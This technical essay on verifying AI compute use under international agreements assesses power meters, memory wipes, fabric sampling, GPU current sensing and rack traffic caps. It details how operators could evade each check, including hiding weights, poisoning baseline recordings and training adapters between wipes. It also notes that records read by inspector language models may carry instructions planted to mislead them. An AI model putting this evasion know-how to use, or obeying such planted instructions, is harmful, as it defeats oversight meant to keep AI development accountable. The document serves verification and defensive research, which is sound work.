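Much of the conclusion follows from an assumption in a footnote, that the verifier re-executes the declared work to explain the recorded traffic. To judge what a model was used for, the verifier needs the true text of the request and the identity of the model. If an unapproved model wrote the answer, re-running the approved one will normally produce something different, and the verifier will see the mismatch before anyone has to judge the content.

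But this works only for activity that leaves something to explain, and a training run that has not yet sent anything outside leaves no results at the frontend. The overview would also allow checks on server memory, and storage taps would record any checkpoints the run sent to shared disks. The sampling rate also matters, because ten challenges are plenty when three-eighths of the answers are illicit but would almost certainly miss the load of a single undeclared model. Storage taps therefore remain useful even where a verifier can check for misuse.

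Use is also difficult to check because deciding whether a request breaks a rule takes judgement, whereas looking up a model on a list gives a clear yes or no. The overview's examples of forbidden uses include covert influence campaigns and fraud. A request to find flaws in a program may read the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a foreign military, so the verifier may also need to know who sent it.

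The overview suggests using inspector agents, which are language models that read challenged records inside the sealed cluster. It cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which Claude classified jobs as training or inference from measurements such as power and temperature. Recognising a forbidden purpose is harder. Anthropic's Clio system comes closer to doing this, since it analyses how people use Claude and has detected coordinated misuse, but the company deliberately does not connect its output to automated enforcement.

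Inspectors can also be wrong, and the text they read may contain instructions meant to mislead them. But the records remain available, so the verifier can examine them again with better software, and a cheater would have to fool future inspectors as well as present ones.

### Accounting for accelerator time

A model can do a great deal of computing to produce a short answer. It might write a billion tokens while searching a program for weaknesses, then report a single page. That page is about 24,000 bits, which would take four minutes to send at 100 bits per second. Cankaya and colleagues therefore call for a separate check on how much computing the accelerators did, since verified work that filled all their time would leave none for a hidden job.

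In October, the 4,096 accelerators had a combined 3.05 million hours available. Generating five trillion tokens takes about 0.92 million hours at the estimated speed. The remaining 2.1 million hours could produce the three trillion extra tokens almost four times. The operator will say that the accelerators were idle during those hours, which is plausible because any service needs spare capacity for busy periods.

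Measuring power is an obvious way to check for extra use, since every calculation takes energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing a perfect power meter could miss because the energy per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, an older accelerator, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers in the calculation. The verifier has to accept any energy total that honest work could have produced. If the declared work used less than the highest such total, the difference could have powered hidden work.

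The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. With the paper's measurements, the limit is the smaller of two values:

β(*h*) = min[2.14*h* + 0.26, 2(1 − *h*)].

Here *h* is the declared work and β is the largest amount of hidden work that the meter cannot rule out, both as shares of the machine's capacity. The first value comes from energy and the second from time. The factor of 2 allows for hidden work in 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast.

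| Declared work | Hidden work the meter cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 0% of capacity | 26% |
| 30% | 90% |
| 42% | 116% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 95% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% |

These are upper limits that a cheater might not reach in practice, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hides at least 41%. If the verifier can re-run the declared work under the observed conditions and impose further restrictions, the worst case falls to 5.9%. For the 100,000-accelerator cluster, that is still 59 times the 0.1% in nacicankaya's example. The measurements come from single A100s, so the figures for a whole data centre could differ.

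Language models make the accounting harder because a server can generate text at full speed while much of its arithmetic capacity is unused. The *System overview* therefore proposes simulating memory use as well as arithmetic, and comparing the result with the number of tokens produced.

Other measurements identify the kind of work, which helps little here because extra requests to a declared model are the same kind of work as declared requests. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether an external meter can reveal training at a site whose declared work is something else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares a GPU's supply current with a signature of the declared work. The signature for token generation was stable over five days, and the check wrongly flagged only 5 of 850 time windows, but extra requests to the declared model should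 produce much the same signature.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores whether timing and memory measurements can show how busy a GPU is when the verifier cannot trust the GPU's counters. Kimpson and colleagues caution that test tasks sent to a GPU still run on the operator's untrusted hardware.

The verifier can check that servers that are supposed to be idle have no room for a model. The *System overview* describes filling a server's memory with random data and then requesting random samples of it, which the server must return by a deadline. A server that has kept all the data has no space left for weights. Filling a whole pod's memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its drives would take hours. The method needs more testing, partly because a server might fetch the data from a neighbour in time to answer.

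*notes on software based compute usage verification* sketches a stricter version, in which requests come so close together that the accelerator has no time for other work. To extend this to machines that are running an approved model, the paper relies on cryptography that would slow them down enormously.

Wiping idle servers would also make some extra use visible to storage taps, because the servers would have to reload the model before they could work. Suppose the October operator kept 90 copies loaded and wiped the servers for the other 166. The 90 copies could write at most 5.8 trillion tokens in the month. To reach eight trillion, the operator would need at least 35 more copies running all month, and loading them from shared storage would add 35 terabytes to the record. But the operator would respond more slowly to sudden demand, because wiped servers would need time to reload.

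## How an undeclared model can be missed, and what would catch it

Storage taps can miss an undeclared model because its weights may already be in accelerator memory or may get there without crossing a tapped link. Ordinary engineering often makes this possible. Servers keep files on their own drives, accelerators copy weights to each other, and training runs hold many of their recovery copies in memory. Operators do these things to save time, so finding them at a site is not a sign of cheating.

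Either someone brought an undeclared model's weights into the building, or accelerators in the building computed them. The verifier can use other measurements to cover the routes that storage taps miss.

| Why the weights never cross a storage tap | Ordinary reason | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| They were already inside the server | Faster restarts | Memory challenges and wipes |
| Another accelerator sent them | Adding copies quickly, reinforcement learning | Random samples of the compute fabric |
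| The operator trained the model on site and rarely saved it | Faster recovery from failures | Samples of the compute fabric, GPU current, traffic caps |

Engineers have tested some of these measurements on a handful of chips. Others exist only as calculations.

### Weights already inside the servers

Servers often reload weights from their own memory, and developers save many checkpoints only to drives inside the servers. A file already on such a drive when the verifier installed the taps could stay there for years and be loaded at any time without crossing the storage fabric.

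Older servers have little accelerator memory to spare for a second model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, so a declared 1-terabyte model leaves 280 gigabytes, and the KV caches need most of that. Newer machines have more room. Lucid Computing bases its calculations on Nvidia's GB200 rack, which has 72 accelerators and 30.5 terabytes of fast memory. A declared 6-terabyte model leaves 24.5 terabytes for caches and anything else, so a hidden 1-terabyte model would fit easily.

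The verifier can test what a server holds in memory by asking for random pieces of it and timing the replies, which *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* calls a memory challenge. If the operator says a server holds model A, the server should be able to return any piece of A at once. Passing this test proves that A is there, but the server could also hold a second model. To rule that out, the verifier needs the server to overwrite all of its memory and prove that it has done so.

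### How a memory wipe works

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of the wipe mentioned earlier, in which a server fills its memory with random data and must return samples of it by a deadline. In the version tested, the verifier sends only a short random number, called a seed, and the server computes the data from it.

The verifier also knows the seed, so it can work out the right answers without storing a copy of the data. A server that kept a hidden model would have to recompute missing pieces of its data when asked. To make this too slow, Amodo Design computes each piece by hashing earlier pieces. Recomputing any piece that the verifier might ask for takes at least 65,536 hashes, but the processor in the test could compute only 40,900 within the 1-millisecond time limit.

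This protection makes the wipe slower, because the server has to compute many intermediate values that it then discards. If it treated 130 gibibytes of memory as a single block, it would have to compute 9.1 trillion hashes, about 2,000 for every one it keeps, which would take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into many smaller blocks reduces the time to minutes.

| Task | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
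| Fill one 1-terabyte drive | 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| Wipe the accelerator memory and ordinary memory of one GB200 tray | 43 minutes | Scaled up from tests on an H200 server |
| Wipe a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of drives | About 24 hours | Scaled up from the single drive |

These times correct an earlier version of the post, which left out part of the security requirement. The drive was the bottleneck because it could not sustain its advertised 4,000 megabytes per second. It slowed sharply after about 12 gigabytes and averaged about 170 megabytes per second over the whole terabyte. Amodo Design thinks writing to several drives in parallel might help.

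A 43-minute wipe once a month would take up 0.1% of an operator's accelerator time, whereas a 24-hour wipe would take up over 3%. Moving the large drives out of the servers and behind a tapped link, where they become ordinary shared storage, would be less burdensome. Lucid Computing proposes a milder rule, under which the operator declares its local storage, keeps it below a cap and lets inspectors check it.

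If the verifier wipes connected servers one at a time, a hidden file can move from one to another. The 1-millisecond limit does not prevent this, because a server can fetch data from a neighbour over a fast network in 1 to 2 microseconds, according to the figures in the *System overview*. Reading its own memory takes 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds. A precise timer close to the server could in principle detect the difference, but nobody seems to have demonstrated this. Until someone does, the verifier needs to wipe all connected servers at the same time or disconnect them from each other first.

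The wipe also has to leave some memory intact, since the server needs its basic software. Amodo Design aims to keep this below 1 gibibyte. That is far too little for a frontier model but enough for about 20 adapters of the average size given earlier.

A wipe clears the servers only at one moment, but the verifier then knows that any model running on them later either came from outside the wiped group or was trained there after the wipe.

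### Copies sent between accelerators

Zhu and colleagues' loading system, described earlier, starts new copies of a model by sending the weights directly from accelerators already running it. Operators also have a reason to do this in reinforcement learning, where the training accelerators keep changing the weights and the servers that generate the next attempts need the new version. Sending it over the compute fabric avoids writing a file and reading it back. A long run can therefore produce hundreds of versions of a model that never reach shared storage.

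If the first copy of a model came through the storage network, later copying hides only how many copies are running. The gap is more serious if the first copy was already on site or the accelerators had just trained it.

The compute fabric carries too much traffic to record in full, so nacicankaya proposes sampling it. Each link between scalable units gets an optical splitter, and an optical switch connects one link at a time, chosen at random, to the recording equipment. The operator cannot avoid the monitored link because it does not know which one that is. Based on component prices, the equipment for 256 links would cost an estimated $25,000, or 0.2% of the unit's price. Nobody has reported building the system.

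The estimate allows for recording 0.01% of the traffic, or about 20 gigabits per second. Whether that catches a copied model depends on how the sampler divides its time between links. Suppose one unit sends another a 1-terabyte model over 16 of the 256 links, at 400 gigabits per second each. The transfer takes 1.25 seconds. If the sampler records each link for a full second, it can take only one sample every 20 seconds and has under a 1% chance of catching any of the transfer. If it records for a millisecond at a time, it can take 64 samples during the transfer and has a 98% chance. A fast optical switch, which makes such short samples possible, therefore improves detection more than a somewhat higher sampling rate would.

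The sealed cluster can look up a sampled piece of weights in the registry. To check a sampled gradient, it can repeat the relevant part of the training step from a declared checkpoint. Both kinds of sample need the same kind of label as a slice of KV cache.

Training that spans several units is much easier to catch than a single copy, because it uses the compute fabric constantly. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) uses the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the gradients for one training step take up 1.34 terabytes, and each copy of the model must both send and receive that much. With a step every 10 seconds, that comes to about 270 gigabytes per second for each copy, or 23,000 terabytes a day. A sampler that records 0.01% of this traffic would still collect more than 2 terabytes a day.

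### Copper racks and very large pods

Sampling works only on traffic that passes through an optical splitter. In Nvidia's current large racks, copper cables connect 72 accelerators that have 13.5 terabytes of memory in total. An operator could copy a 1-terabyte model from one part of such a rack to another over these cables, and the data would never pass through a splitter.

Rack memory is also growing. Nvidia's planned NVL576 is due to have about 150 terabytes of accelerator memory, enough to hold the training state of a 10-trillion-parameter model, which takes 140 terabytes at 14 bytes per parameter. nacicankaya thinks one such rack could pre-train a model that counted as frontier in April 2026, and calls secret work inside a single copper-wired rack arguably the worst case for the verifier.

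Google's TPU pods have a similar blind spot on a larger scale. A pod can join more than 9,000 accelerators, so taps between pods could miss an entire frontier training run. The links inside a pod are optical but hard to tap. The optical switches between them already use up much of the light that a splitter would need. Each fibre also carries light in both directions at the same wavelength, so the verifier would have to separate the two directions first, which loses still more light.

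Storage and frontend taps matter more at these sites. The training data and any starting weights still have to enter the rack or pod, and the finished model has to leave it before other machines can run it. The verifier also depends more on wipes, because without them the starting weights could already be there.

### Training that rarely saves

A run that recovers from failures using copies in memory, as Zyphra's jobs and Han and colleagues' TierCheck do, leaves few traces on the storage fabric. nacicankaya also expects checkpoints to go to ordinary memory first, which would spread out their later transfer to storage and make it easier to monitor with taps. This helps only if the operator sends the checkpoints to storage.

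A large run can also recover without a checkpoint because it contains identical replicas of the model. When a server fails, its replacement can copy the lost part of the model from a healthy replica, if each replica holds the full training state. For a trillion-parameter model spread over 64 servers, one server's part is about 220 gigabytes. Copying it over eight links of 400 gigabits per second takes about half a second, and no file reaches shared storage.

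A developer would still want some checkpoints on shared storage, because a power cut can destroy every copy in memory at once. Losing 30 days of work on 16,000 accelerators would waste 11.5 million accelerator-hours, worth $23 million to $46 million at the $2 to $4 per hour that Lucid Computing uses for illustration. A company would save a few checkpoints to avoid that risk, but a government that badly wanted a secret model might accept it.

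Regularly wiping the servers would take away much of the benefit of keeping an undeclared training run inside them. Before each wipe, the operator would have to move the training state out of the servers or lose the run. For a trillion-parameter model, that means sending about 14 terabytes past the storage taps and reading it back after the wipe. Between wipes, the verifier can look for training by its electricity use or the traffic it needs.

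### Recognising training from a GPU's current

The current that a GPU draws varies with what it is computing, and Gargiulo and Kulp explain why training looks different from inference. Inference uses only the forward pass, in which data moves through the model. Training adds a backward pass to calculate the gradients, and then updates the weights. Memory speed probably limits the update, so the arithmetic circuits do less and the GPU briefly draws less power. A probe on the power cable can detect this dip without relying on the chip's own counters, which the operator's software could falsify.

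Their classifier learns from labelled examples of training, while the check in Tom Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* learns only from recordings of declared work and flags everything else. The verifier therefore does not have to guess every disguise in advance. Kimpson clamped a probe around the supply cable of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU was idle, ran a small, 168-million-parameter language model, trained it, or did other work. Software divided the recordings into five-second windows, described the shape of each window's signal with 25 numbers, and scored how much it differed from the declared work.

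Kimpson tried to hide the training in five ways, such as alternating it with inference or running both at once. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including the disguised runs. In a separate test of continuous monitoring, an alarm started when the check flagged three of five successive windows. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden in declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

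The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no false alarms during text generation, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as six an hour.

Even one alarm per accelerator every 8.8 hours would be too many to investigate individually, because a site with 4,096 accelerators would have about 465 an hour. The verifier could instead look for many accelerators in alarm at once, since large training runs use hundreds or thousands of them together. In the test, idle GPUs spent at most about 0.1% of their time in alarm. If false alarms are independent, about four of the site's accelerators would be in alarm at any moment, and a training run on 1,000 would be obvious. Nobody has tested whether false alarms are independent, and a software update across the site might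 set off many at once.

The verifier's recordings of declared work are also a weak point, because the operator controls the GPU during recording. In one of Kimpson's tests, mixing about 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of recordings raised the alarm threshold enough to hide one of the disguised runs completely. The check raised no more false alarms than usual, so the verifier would have seen no sign of a problem. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recordings and to test the monitor with known training that resembles the declared work as closely as possible. They would also have to record on several days, because a check based on a single day's recording wrongly flagged 29% of the text generation from other days.

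An alarm means only that the work does not match the declaration. Non-AI programs kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time, and an honest operator's undeclared weather simulation would do the same. On this evidence, current sensing can detect hidden training. Every AI workload in the test used the same model, however, so current sensing has not been shown to detect a server generating text with an undeclared model that was already on it instead of the declared one.

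### Capping each rack's traffic

A low enough cap on traffic in and out of each rack makes large-scale training impractically slow but barely affects inference. Training across racks exchanges gradients, which take far more bandwidth than the text that inference sends and receives.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic between two servers with two A100 GPUs each. Traffic averaged about 1 gigabyte per second during training and about 10 kilobytes per second during text inference, 100,000 times less. Image generation reached 700 kilobytes per second. They also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers work separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging results. It cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still reached 150 to 200 megabytes per second, far above their alarm level of 1 megabyte per second.

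Their monitor was ordinary software running on the operator's own machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable", so a treaty would need separate hardware to enforce the limit. Loading a model also exceeded the limit, as it would at any site, because a 6-terabyte model would take 69 days to load at 1 megabyte per second. One of their solutions is to send the weights first to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that the weights are permitted and then pass them on at full speed. This would fit well with a registry of declared weights.

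Lucid Computing proposes a cap of 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second in each direction for a whole GB200 rack. It estimates that even an image-heavy workload would need at most half of that. A router would also send each request to a random rack to prevent the operator from directing training data to a particular rack.

The firm then calculates what this would do to someone training a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times its estimate for a current frontier model:

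1. At 8 bytes per parameter, the training state is 480 terabytes. A rack has 30.5 terabytes of fast memory, so the model has to spread over at least 16 racks.
2. Each token's data crosses the 15 boundaries between those racks twice, once forwards and once backwards. At about 33 kilobytes per crossing, one token needs nearly 1 megabyte of traffic.
3. A rack limited to 125 megabytes per second can therefore process about 127 tokens per second, compared with 12,000 without the cap. Training is 94 times slower.
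4. Because of the random router, data reaches the right rack only about once in 16 attempts, so the slowdown grows to about 1,500 times.
5. If the operator can compress the data by a factor of four without harming the training, the slowdown falls to about 370 times.

Lucid rounds the estimated 370-fold slowdown down to "at least 350". At 370-fold, a fleet of 720,000 accelerators would need about four years for a run that 32,000 could otherwise finish in three months. These figures come from an analysis that Lucid generated with Claude, not from measurements, and Lucid published the design before building it or testing it against attacks. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a testbed at Lucid where a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

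The random router accounts for a factor of 16 in the estimated slowdown. Lucid calculates that the slowdown could fall to a factor of about 25 if the operator decided which racks shared a router. It proposes that the auditor assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them periodically.

The cap would also make weight loads much easier to catch. If weights have to enter the rack through the same link, loading a 6-terabyte model takes

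6,000,000 megabytes ÷ 125 megabytes per second = 48,000 seconds, or about 13 hours.

Even a 1-terabyte model would take over two hours to load, so the verifier would have plenty of time to notice. Hashing all the traffic would also become cheap. A unit of 256 accelerators is about three and a half of these racks, which together could receive at most 3.6 gigabits per second, compared with the 3,000 gigabits per second that the storage taps costed earlier have to handle.

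Compliant operators seem likely to notice the cap when they serve AI agents, although Lucid expects that they won't. In Wu and colleagues' traces, almost all of an agent's context carries over from one turn to the next. If each turn goes to a random rack, that rack normally won't have the cache for the earlier text. Fetching the cache for an average turn, at DeepSeek-V3's size per token, would fill the rack's link for 18 seconds, and recomputing it would mean processing 76 times as many tokens. The newest compressed caches would cut the transfer to about a quarter of a second, which is still slow for a rack that serves a thousand conversations at once. Companies that update their models continuously would also have to wait 13 hours for each new 6-terabyte version to load.

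### Fine-tuning inside one rack

A trick that defeats current sensing will not usually defeat a traffic cap. Mixing training with decoy inference blurs the current, but the gradients still have to cross the network. Conversely, exchanging gradients less often reduces the traffic, but the current still dips at each update.

Both checks are weakest when the operator makes small changes to an existing model within a single rack. The cap does not limit traffic inside the rack, and Lucid Computing excludes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning there from its claims. But training an entire frontier model on one rack would take 110 years for the firm's reference run, and 11 years for a run a tenth of that size.

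Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest test for current sensing was LoRA training diluted with inference. Their classifier, trained on other disguises but not this one, detected it in 48 to 88% of five-second recordings. Adding a rule that checks for the dip during the update raised this to at least 98%. Taking more recordings may not make up for a low detection rate, because a disguise that works once on a particular model may well keep working. If misses were independent, ten recordings would catch the training 99.9% of the time, even at a 48% detection rate. Kimpson did not test diluted LoRA.

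The resulting adapter is still hard to use elsewhere. If the operator loads it onto another rack from shared storage, the storage taps record data that matches nothing in the registry. If it stays on the same rack, the next wipe should destroy it unless it fits into the small area the wipe doesn't cover. If the rack uses it to answer outside requests, re-running a sample of those requests should expose it. The operator's best chance of avoiding detection is therefore to train, use and delete the adapter inside one rack between two wipes, without sending any of its answers outside.
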